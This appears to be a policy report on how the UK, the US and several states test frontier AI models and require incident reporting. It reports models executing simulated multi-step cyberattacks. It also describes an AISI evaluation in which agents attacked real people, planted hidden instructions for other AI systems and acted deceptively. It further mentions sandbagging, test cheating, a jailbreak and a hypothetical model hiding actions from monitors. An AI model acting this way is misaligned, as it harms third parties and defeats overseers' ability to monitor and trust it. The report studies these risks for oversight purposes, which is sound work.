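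A real attack requires many such steps in sequence, across several machines. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network in which an attacker needs 32 steps to get from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview had ten attempts with 100 million tokens each. It was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in three of the ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In "Cooling Tower", a second simulation that represents industrial control equipment, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part and never finished.

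The testers had told the model to attack and had given it access to the network. They wanted to know what it could do, and they would have learned little from a refusal. For the same reason, AISI sometimes tests models without the filters that block dangerous requests from ordinary customers. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that it did so in cyber tests in July 2026. AISI tests safeguards separately. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, Narayan (2026) said that AISI works with companies to assess their safeguards and suggest improvements.

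The company and the British government are usually the first to see the results. Until December 2025, AISI shared its findings mainly with them, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI only makes suggestions, so a company that receives a worrying result can strengthen its filters, restrict who may use the model, delay the release or do nothing.

A company may also go on training the model after the test. AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview. In May 2026, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this version finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. The rise from three to six on "The Last Ones" could be luck. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would get at least six of their nine combined successes nearly one time in five. Its success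 at "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before, is better evidence of a real improvement. AISI concluded that a model can change notably without getting a new name, so a government that tests each model only once may have a result for a version nobody uses.

### An estimate revised once and then exceeded

In December 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public overview of two years of testing, which covered more than 30 models. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the report's subjects as cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people. AISI describes the report as a way for governments, companies and the public to share an understanding of what the best models can do. AISI's cyber measurements show how soon such a report can go out of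 date.

AISI tracks models' cyber ability with a measure called a time horizon, which is the length of hacking task a model would complete 80% of the time. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to do it. AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others. To estimate a model's time horizon, it runs the model on the full set of short and long tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. AISI then fits an exponential curve to the time horizons of the best models of each period to estimate how many months the horizon takes to double.

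In November 2025 the estimate was 8 months. By February 2026 it was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. AISI then tested Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI said it could not yet tell whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

A small calculation shows what the revision means for planning. If the horizon starts at T₀ and doubles every m months, then after t months it is

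T = T₀ × 2^(t/m)

Going from 16 minutes to a working day of 8 hours takes just under five doublings, or about 39 months at the November rate and 23 months at the February rate. Suppose a government programme to strengthen hospital computer systems would take 30 months. It would finish nine months before AI could reliably do a day's expert hacking under the first estimate, and seven months after under the second. Progress may have been faster than either estimate. Well under a year after Sonnet 4.5 came out, Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, although six tasks are too few to establish a horizon of that length.

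Ministers could have learned from a single report how good the models were in November, and perhaps how fast they had improved, but not that the estimated rate was wrong. To find that out, AISI needed to keep the same staff, tasks and testing conditions long enough to compare new models with old ones. So it limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, although it knew that a higher limit would give better scores. Measuring inside government also had the advantage that AISI knew about the February estimate some months before the public did.

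The revised figure is still uncertain because it depends on a small number of models, though the pre-Mythos estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one of them is left out. Data from METR, a US non-profit that measures the same thing for software engineering, also support the figure, implying a doubling time of 4.2 months.

AISI has also used repeated measurement to estimate how far freely downloadable models lag behind the best ones. It found a gap of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. In a later test of two newer Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, it put the gap at 4 to 7 months. When AISI finds a dangerous cyber ability in a company's closed model, officials across government have roughly that long to prepare before anyone can download a model with a similar ability.

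### Where the tests run out

AISI's hacking tasks are now almost too easy to measure the best models. With the token limit in place, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. METR has the same problem and calls its readings above 16 hours unreliable. The measurements are therefore least informative about the most worrying models. AISI is building harder tests, but replacing tests makes it more difficult to compare new models with old ones, and that comparison revealed the change of pace.

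The simulated networks were also easier to attack than most real ones because nobody defended them and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had a way in, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The finding is therefore much more useful to a school or a small hospital than to a bank.

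A model may also recognise that it is being tested. It could then behave better than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately fail at something it can do. A reassuring result is therefore weaker evidence than an alarming one, such as a model completing a 32-step attack, which shows that it has the ability. High scores can also mislead. If a model reaches the answer by a shortcut the testers missed, its score is weak evidence of the skill they meant to measure. AISI has studied what it calls cheating, where a model breaks the stated rules of a task or goes beyond its scope. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports AISI's suggestion that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect.

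Realistic tests carry risks of their own. On 28 July 2026 AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a cyber evaluation. AISI had run the evaluation 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, about 8%, agents had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, of which Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Scientific American reports that agents sent malicious files to real people and planted hidden instructions meant to manipulate other AI systems. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not broken out of a closed environment. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters.

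AISI disclosed the incident in early August. Its technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), says that the attempts failed and that AISI knows of no real-world harm. AISI asked readers to interpret the episode with caution. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* notes that customers could not buy either model in the configuration used. AISI contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it. But the activity began on 25 July and may have gone unnoticed for up to three days, even though AISI specialises in this danger.

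AISI learned something from the incident that it might not have learned from a closed test. It called one sequence its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. This finding doesn't justify the method, because the people the agents contacted had not agreed to take part. A government that wants realistic tests has to fund closer monitoring while they run and accept that its own laboratory can cause the kind of incident it was set up to warn about.

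### What the findings have changed

Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing DSIT's annual report, write that AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. That number doesn't show how many the companies fixed. Few public accounts connect a particular AISI finding to a change in a product. Companies may well make such changes without announcing them, since a detailed description of a flaw could help an attacker. But the secrecy makes it hard for Parliament to judge what the testing achieves, or to notice if a company ignores AISI's findings.

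AISI's influence on public advice is easier to see. It tracks how quickly AI's cyber capabilities are improving, partly to help governments prepare, and works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on defending their computers. Together they published guidance on how defenders can use frontier AI and prepare for it. AISI's report on Mythos Preview also directed readers to the NCSC's basic security scheme. This was a modest but sensible use of the findings, because the model had done best against systems that lacked basic protection.

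AISI also has a route to senior officials through its new vice-chair, Jade Leung, who became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce in September 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Her role there should help AISI's warnings reach a decision-maker.

Testing does not help if the decision-maker has no power to act. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. It called for a statutory right of access to models. It also called for a new regulator that could delay or prohibit a release, as the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* explains. AISI would remain separate and supply the technical evidence. Keeping the two apart is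 reasonable, since engineers at a company may speak more freely to a laboratory that cannot punish their employer. A legal right of access would still be hard to enforce because, as the committee notes, US and Chinese companies develop most of the strongest models outside British jurisdiction. Britain's main way to enforce it would probably be to restrict access to the British market.

The institute's best-documented effect on a government decision came at the end of November 2026. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, and his office published the letter the next day. The institute said that companies' growing use of AI to build their next models had brought AI that improves itself without human involvement "a lot closer in recent months". It also said there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable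 systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham quoted the institute's conclusion to MPs, including its statement that it remained highly uncertain.

Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he would seek an international agreement on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. AISI is to publish details of proposed international standards. AISI was one of several influences on him. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* mentions that he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend, and that a cyberattack, apparently carried out with AI tools, had recently hit the Department for Work and Pensions. The announcement gave the government no new powers over frontier models. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent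 and offered them AISI's help with independent testing.

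## Voluntary pre-release testing in the United States

The United States founded its AI testing body, the US AI Safety Institute, in November 2023, the same month as Britain founded its own. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards and mostly does not regulate. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. Britain has a well-funded laboratory but little power over the companies whose models it tests. The US laboratory is small, but the government has more power over the companies because most of the leading ones are within its jurisdiction. In June 2026 it got one of them to switch off its two most advanced models.

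### A small centre with three names

American testing began with a set of voluntary commitments that companies including OpenAI and Anthropic made to President Biden in July 2023. One was to test their models' security both internally and with outsiders. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* reported that only some of the 16 signatories the publication contacted would say explicitly that they still intended to keep the commitments.

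NIST obtained firmer terms from Anthropic and OpenAI, which agreed to give it access to major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for US legislators, notes that these agreements left out other leading developers and included no provision for informing the public about the tests.

Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, but the institute survived under its new name, focusing more on national security and less on safety in general. By May 2026 it had agreements with five developers and had completed more than 40 evaluations. The answers to FedScoop had given little reason to expect voluntary testing to outlast a change of president.

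The public has seen few of the results. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* mentions published assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and says CAISI had revealed little about how it evaluates models. In June 2026 reports emerged that it had stopped publishing. By August members of Congress were asking why, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), and the White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the centre in November. Outsiders could partly replace the reports on the Chinese models, which anyone can download and test, but not a report on an American model that only the company and the government have used.

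The centre has also lost directors quickly. Collin Burns left in April 2026, within a week of starting. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* repeats a Washington Post report that the White House had him removed after realising that he had once worked for Anthropic, with which the administration was in a dispute. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, took over and resigned in July after three months. NDTV reported that the administration did not disclose why he left. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, has been acting director since. If the report about Burns is right, his removal is a bad sign for recruitment, because people who know how to test frontier models often learned to do so at one of the few companies that build them.

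Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. The Associated Press puts this at about an eighth of the annual budget of Britain's AISI. If AISI spreads the extra money it won in October over four years, the fraction will drop to about a twelfth. The $10 million is also about an eighth of the $84 million a year that Watney thinks a US centre would need to do its assigned job.

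Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee unanimously approved a bill in June that would give CAISI a basis in statute and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know how much the centre needed. Even if the bill passes, Congress will have to appropriate the money separately.

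In November two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Neither is quoted as saying that anyone had altered a finding, but critics worry that someone could, and that findings might be softened to suit the AI industry. This would be hard to detect, because an informal arrangement need not leave a record of who saw a draft or what they wanted changed.

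### How Executive Order 14409 works

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. He had called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* recounts. The full text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a process that works roughly as follows:

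1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities.
2. The director of the NSA determines what counts as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
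3. A developer can find out from the government whether a model it is still building meets that description.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, with protections for the company's secrets.
5. The developer and the government together choose those trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure such as banks and utilities.

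The definition therefore covers models based on what they can do in cyber tests, and would exclude one that was poor at hacking but could help somebody make a pathogen. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, by Rosen and O'Brien, collects reactions from their colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington think tank. The researchers broadly welcome the order but want the definition to include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, as well as the ability to speed up AI research.

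The 30 days are a maximum, so a company could offer three and still comply with the order. The period ends when trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. The institute's researchers expect agencies to spend this period both testing the model and using it on their own defences, and they note that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them. The order also does not specify what happens if the tests go badly. The researchers wanted the final framework to state how companies should act on a worrying result before releasing the model any further.

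Another gap is the testing of models that companies use internally. Step 4 is timed backward from a release, but developers use their best models internally first, often for a long time, and may never release some of them. O'Brien argues that the NSA should test these models too. A developer could voluntarily submit one for testing under step 3, but would have little reason to.

The order does not mention CAISI and gives NIST's director only a consulting role, even though CAISI, which is part of NIST, was evaluating frontier models before the new process existed. The order provides no new money. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear which organisations would do the technical work of benchmarking, and with what resources.

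The testing section ends with a clause stating that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing an AI model. The clause limits only what officials can do under that section. A later provision preserves all powers that agencies have under other laws, including export control.

### What happened to a company that had not refused

On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department issued an export-control order against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. The order required Anthropic to stop all use of the models by foreign nationals, including those it employed, so the company disabled both models for its customers. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) traces the order to a jailbreak (a way of getting past Fable's safeguards) that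 a trusted partner had found. CNN learned that the partner was Amazon. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to some approved US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. According to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, which draws on a letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on releases of these two models and "future models".

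OpenAI was under no such order, but CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that the company delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request and limited the model to a small group of vetted partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had nothing against extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". Step 5 of the executive order provides for a similar arrangement, though it gives the company a share in the choice.

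In late July, Hess (2026) wrote in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that one open question was whether the process was really voluntary. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) went further in December, writing in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

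No published rule obliges a company to wait for approval, and nobody outside the process knows whether any developer has declined to take part. But a company considering declining knows that the Commerce Department can freeze its main product without using the framework, on evidence the public may never see. It may also remember that the White House reportedly asked in September for new models to be withheld from AISI. In practice, the process is probably close to compulsory for OpenAI and Anthropic, and more likely to be optional for a developer whose models have not yet concerned officials in Washington. The Congressional Research Service warns of a gap in coverage if major developers stay out.

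An informal licence can be worse for a company than a formal one. A licensing statute would normally set out criteria, a deadline for the decision and some way to appeal. Anthropic had none of these in June, and it got its models back by negotiating. The informal approach gave the government flexibility, because it could act within days and reverse itself within three weeks without changing any law. But it left the company and its customers facing uncertainty.

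### A finished framework that nobody may read

The agencies finished their framework by the 1 August deadline. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, stresses that the government was inviting the companies to take part, not compelling them. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

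The Croatian outlet tportal, summarising Axios's reporting in *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft of the framework. The criteria for covered models and the testing method would go only to developers and researchers who needed them. An official said the government will not necessarily publish something even if it is not classified, which seems to be the closest anyone has come to giving a reason for the restriction.

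The executive order classifies the benchmark but does not require the framework around it to be secret. In September CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished and that the White House had not responded to repeated requests for comment. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, has written to the White House asking it to publish the framework. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. Altman chose to reveal that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model, and he called the process "productive".

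There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would no longer measure the model's abilities well. Classified tests can also draw on what the NSA knows about real attacks. But these reasons don't apply to the procedure. The government could publish how long a review lasts, who takes part, what a company must do after a bad result and how it can contest a decision, without helping developers cheat or hackers attack.

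### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the one-page accord commits each company to four layers of control: internal controls that monitor models during training and use, an internal team that checks that those controls work, an external auditor, and a committee of the company's board.

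Trump called this "self-policing". The accord followed a summer in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems. Under the accord, the company hires the people who check its model, rather than having a government agency test it as under the June order. The accord also covers threats beyond cyberattacks, including biological and chemical ones. The Associated Press noted in November that the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance.

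Five days after the accord, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* lists its leaders as Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They answer directly to Trump and his chief of staff. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department, which houses the testing centre, but Kupor's office controls much of federal hiring, which could help with the shortage of experts if the Force made that a priority.

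The Force is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, which would be about 1 February 2027. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the Force, at its first meeting, commissioned an assessment of risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and assigned Michael to set up incident reporting.

Members of the Force met the signatories on 3 December, and the meeting produced two target dates. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards, and its board committee should have met to review compliance. Hashim and colleagues describe the 31 December date as a deadline set by the Force. The White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration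 officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) says the companies agreed to it, and says only that they "will aim" to hold the board meetings. No penalty for missing either date has been reported.

The dates improve on the accord itself because, from January, anyone can ask a company who its auditor is. But the order of events is odd, since an auditor hired on time may spend its first month with no agreed minimum to audit against. It is also unclear whether the six companies will share one set of standards or each write their own. And a company that chooses and pays its auditor can limit what the auditor sees. The Associated Press makes this point about the independent evaluators that OpenAI and Anthropic already promote, which the companies can drop.

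In the same article, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil-rights group, asks what government testing is for if companies are to hire their own evaluators. A reasonable answer is that an auditor can check whether one company's controls work as the company claims, while a government laboratory can run the same tests on every company's models, compare them over time and use classified knowledge of threats. The administration has not publicly divided the work between the two. Nat Purser, whose institute wants audits to be compulsory for all frontier developers, argues in the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that models are becoming harder to oversee as they grow more powerful, which is a reason to settle the question soon.

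### Secrecy, control and who checks the testers

Supporters of the June order see it as a foundation. Rosen argues that classified benchmarks, a process for identifying covered models and closer work with industry are important steps towards a more systematic approach, even though the order concentrates on cybersecurity. The Congressional Research Service thinks a pre-release review could reveal vulnerabilities earlier. Secrecy could also improve the government's access, because companies may show more to an agency that can keep information confidential.

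White House control has advantages too. Some people who spoke to the Associated Press thought that being closer to the president might bring the testing centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The president's staff are also less likely to miss a warning sent directly to them, and they can act on it quickly.

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan (Iris) Liu for the Federation of American Scientists, makes the best-developed objection. It argues that, under the order, the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, and no qualified outsider can catch an error. If the threshold is too high, a dangerous model escapes review, and the official who set the threshold also certifies that the model was below it. There are also no public criteria for trusted partners, so nobody can judge whether a company deserved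 early access or was unfairly denied it.

The order's wording is less clear than this suggests. It has three bodies develop the benchmark jointly and requires the NSA director to consult several other officials before making a determination. Rosen and O'Brien read it as giving the director only the decision about which models are covered. Still, everyone involved belongs to the executive branch, and most of them work on national security. Consultation among them may catch a technical mistake, but it is weak protection against one they all have a reason to make.

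Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon, should assess the evaluation standards. They already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they do not depend on AI companies for money. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, and federal agencies would still make the final decision. This would keep the tests secret while adding somebody to check them. But the centres work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less well placed to resist pressure from their main customer than to find a flaw in the benchmark. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy suggests also giving other qualified third parties access, mainly because government evaluators may not keep up with the number of new models.

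Suppose direct White House control removed all the extra harm from acting late in the worked example from the first section. The gain would still be lost if less checking cut the detection rate from 80% to about 71%. The drop could easily be larger at a centre with $10 million a year, no permanent director and no outside reviewers. Direct access to the president could instead raise the detection rate if his staff want to hear warnings, but Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times.

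Secrecy also makes false alarms hard to identify. The jailbreak that led to the June freeze may have been as minor as Anthropic claimed, in which case the government shut down two useful products for little reason, or the risks that Anthropic then worked to fix may have been serious. The government has not disclosed those risks, so outsiders can't tell, including developers trying to work out what would get their own models frozen.

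The executive branch can change this system quickly, which is useful while nobody knows what the right rules are. But the next president can also abolish it on their first day in office, as Trump did with Biden's order, and if the testers left, rebuilding the team would take a long time. A statute for the centre would reduce that risk. Congress also has to decide whether to make testing compulsory. The agencies now have directly relevant evidence, including how often the tests found something, what the companies did about it and whether 30 days was long enough. They could share it with the relevant committees in closed session without publishing any test questions.

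## Duties on developers to report and disclose

A government laboratory can test only the models that companies give it, and it learns how those models behave during the test. The companies know much more, including which unreleased models their engineers are using, whether anyone has stolen a model's weights, and what has gone wrong recently. They may also have estimated how dangerous their models are. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require companies to disclose some of this information.

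Unreleased models that companies use internally are the clearest gap in testing, because the American review process is built around a release. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is the state's main AI safety law and covers such models. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of the catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months.

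A company's assessment is also useful when a government has test results to compare it with. If a company rates the risk from a model as low but a government laboratory has seen that model take over a simulated network, officials know what to ask about. Neither source is enough alone, because the tests cover only some of the risks and the company has reasons to play them down.

The worked example from the first section gives a rough idea of what disclosure could add. Suppose a government notices 60% of real dangers in time through testing alone. If company reports reveal half of the dangers that the tests miss, the detection rate rises to 80%, an increase that saves 6, or three times the cost of the whole capacity. If the reports reveal only a tenth of those dangers, the rate rises to 64% and the saving is 1.2. The value of disclosure therefore depends heavily on which events the law requires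 companies to report.

### Publishing and reporting in confidence

Winter and Bullock distinguish transparency requirements, which make companies publish information, from reporting requirements, which make them give it to a public agency. Publication lets academics, journalists and rival companies examine the information at no cost to the government. But a company can't safely publish the details of a security weakness, so an agency can learn more through confidential reports, provided it can keep the information secure and has people who understand it.

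SB 53 requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes, among other things, how they decide whether a model is dangerous and how they protect unreleased weights. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and security details if they explain why and keep the full version for five years. A model's system card, the long technical document that developers already publish at launch, can satisfy the release requirement.

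The company writes its own framework, and the state can fine it for breaking those rules. This gives the company's commitments some legal force, but it also makes vague commitments less risky for the company than precise ones. The company can change an inconvenient commitment if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies much of the Californian text. The two laws' framework requirements differ slightly, although the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls them identical. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the final wording, requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires it only to describe how it "approaches" them. A regulator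 in New York therefore has slightly better grounds for rejecting a vague framework.

### Four regimes compared

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | US Commerce Department rule, proposed in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Developers of the most advanced models, about five companies |
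| What is sent | Safety framework, report on each model, serious incidents | Critical safety incidents, summaries of internal-use risk | The same, plus a registration statement on ownership and contacts | Results of safety tests, measures to protect weights |
| To whom | European AI Office; for incidents, also national authorities where appropriate | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services | Bureau of Industry and Security |
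| How fast | Incidents: 2 to 15 days under the Code | Incidents: 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger; summaries: normally quarterly | Incidents: 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger; summaries: quarterly | Every few months |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None took effect |

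Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets specific deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including the theft of a model's weights), ten for a death, and 15 for most other serious harm.

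Article 73 of the same Act creates a separate duty to report incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Sources differ on whether it applies yet. An amending law of July 2026, the Omnibus, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but Article 73 is in a different chapter from those duties. It may therefore already apply but have little effect until the postponed rules determine which systems count as high-risk. The disagreement matters little for frontier developers, because Article 55 covers their models either way.

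Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to require providers of general-purpose models to supply documents or information, and to fine them for false or incomplete answers. A company's first report of an incident is usually short and written before anyone understands the cause, so the right to ask further questions may be more useful to a regulator than the report itself. The Commission can also ask about matters that no reporting duty covers.

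Winter and Bullock note that the Code requires much more detailed documents than the American state laws do, and that some of these documents go to the AI Office. The Code's reports can contain material that a company would have to redact from a public framework.

Under the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring companies that build the most advanced models to report regularly on their safety tests and on how they protect model weights. According to Winter and Bullock, none of the companies the rule would have covered objected to the basic idea when the department asked for comments, although OpenAI and Anthropic wanted changes to the content and frequency of the reports. Some conservatives argued that the Defense Production Act, which the department was relying on, did not give it this authority. The department abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked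 the executive order behind it.

### One incident under SB 53

Suppose that on 1 March a company discovers that a model its engineers use internally has been hiding some of its actions from the company's monitoring software. The company first has to decide whether this is a "critical safety incident". The California Legislature defined that term to cover four things:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
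- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single incident with more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in which a model gave expert help with a weapon, acted criminally without human supervision or escaped control
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

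The model in the example might meet the last definition, the only one that doesn't require anyone to have been harmed. But the company decides whether the deception showed a "materially" higher risk. If the company concludes in good faith that the deception didn't, it has no duty to report, and the state will probably never find out.

The other definitions leave out some serious incidents. If a foreign spy copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, SB 53 would not require the company to report the theft, whereas the European Code would require a report within five days. SB 53 also seems not to cover a case where a model helped somebody make a chemical weapon that killed 40 people, unless someone had stolen the weights or the company had lost control of the model. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the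 OpenAI hack of summer 2026 either, and that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, calls this omission a mistake.

Aviation regulators learn much of what they know from near misses. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has recommended that compulsory AI incident reporting include near misses above some threshold of seriousness, and that officials review the requirements about every six months at first. A broader definition of an incident would produce more reports that turn out not to matter, but officials could probably handle them because so few companies are covered.

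If the company decides that the incident qualifies, it has 15 days to report it, so the report is due by 16 March. In New York it would have 72 hours from when it had good reason to believe that an incident had occurred. On California's form, the company must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. The answers could fit on one page. If the company later learns that its report was wrong, it may file an amended one but doesn't have to.

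The report goes to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which must review it. Cal OES or the state attorney general may send it to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency after weighing the risk to trade secrets and security, but neither has to. The public can't obtain it because SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law. Cal OES must also limit access to the quarterly summaries of internal-use risk to staff who need to see them. SB 53 leaves those summaries off the list of documents that California may pass on, while New York may send both the reports and the summaries to other government bodies.

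California can do little after a developer reports an incident. SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to inspect the company, order it to answer questions or make it stop using the model. The attorney general can sue a large developer that failed to report, made a misleading statement or broke its own framework, but an incident is not itself a violation. The maximum penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue must also report incidents, but the penalty section applies only to large developers. New York's law has the same gap.

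These limits make the report useful mainly as a warning. The state can pass it to an agency with stronger powers or use it to argue for a new law.

### What has been filed so far

Anyone can read the large developers' frameworks and system cards on their websites. Reports to the state are confidential, and nobody outside the state government and the companies appears to know how many incidents California has been told about in the law's first year. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the web page through which developers and members of the public file reports, gives no number.

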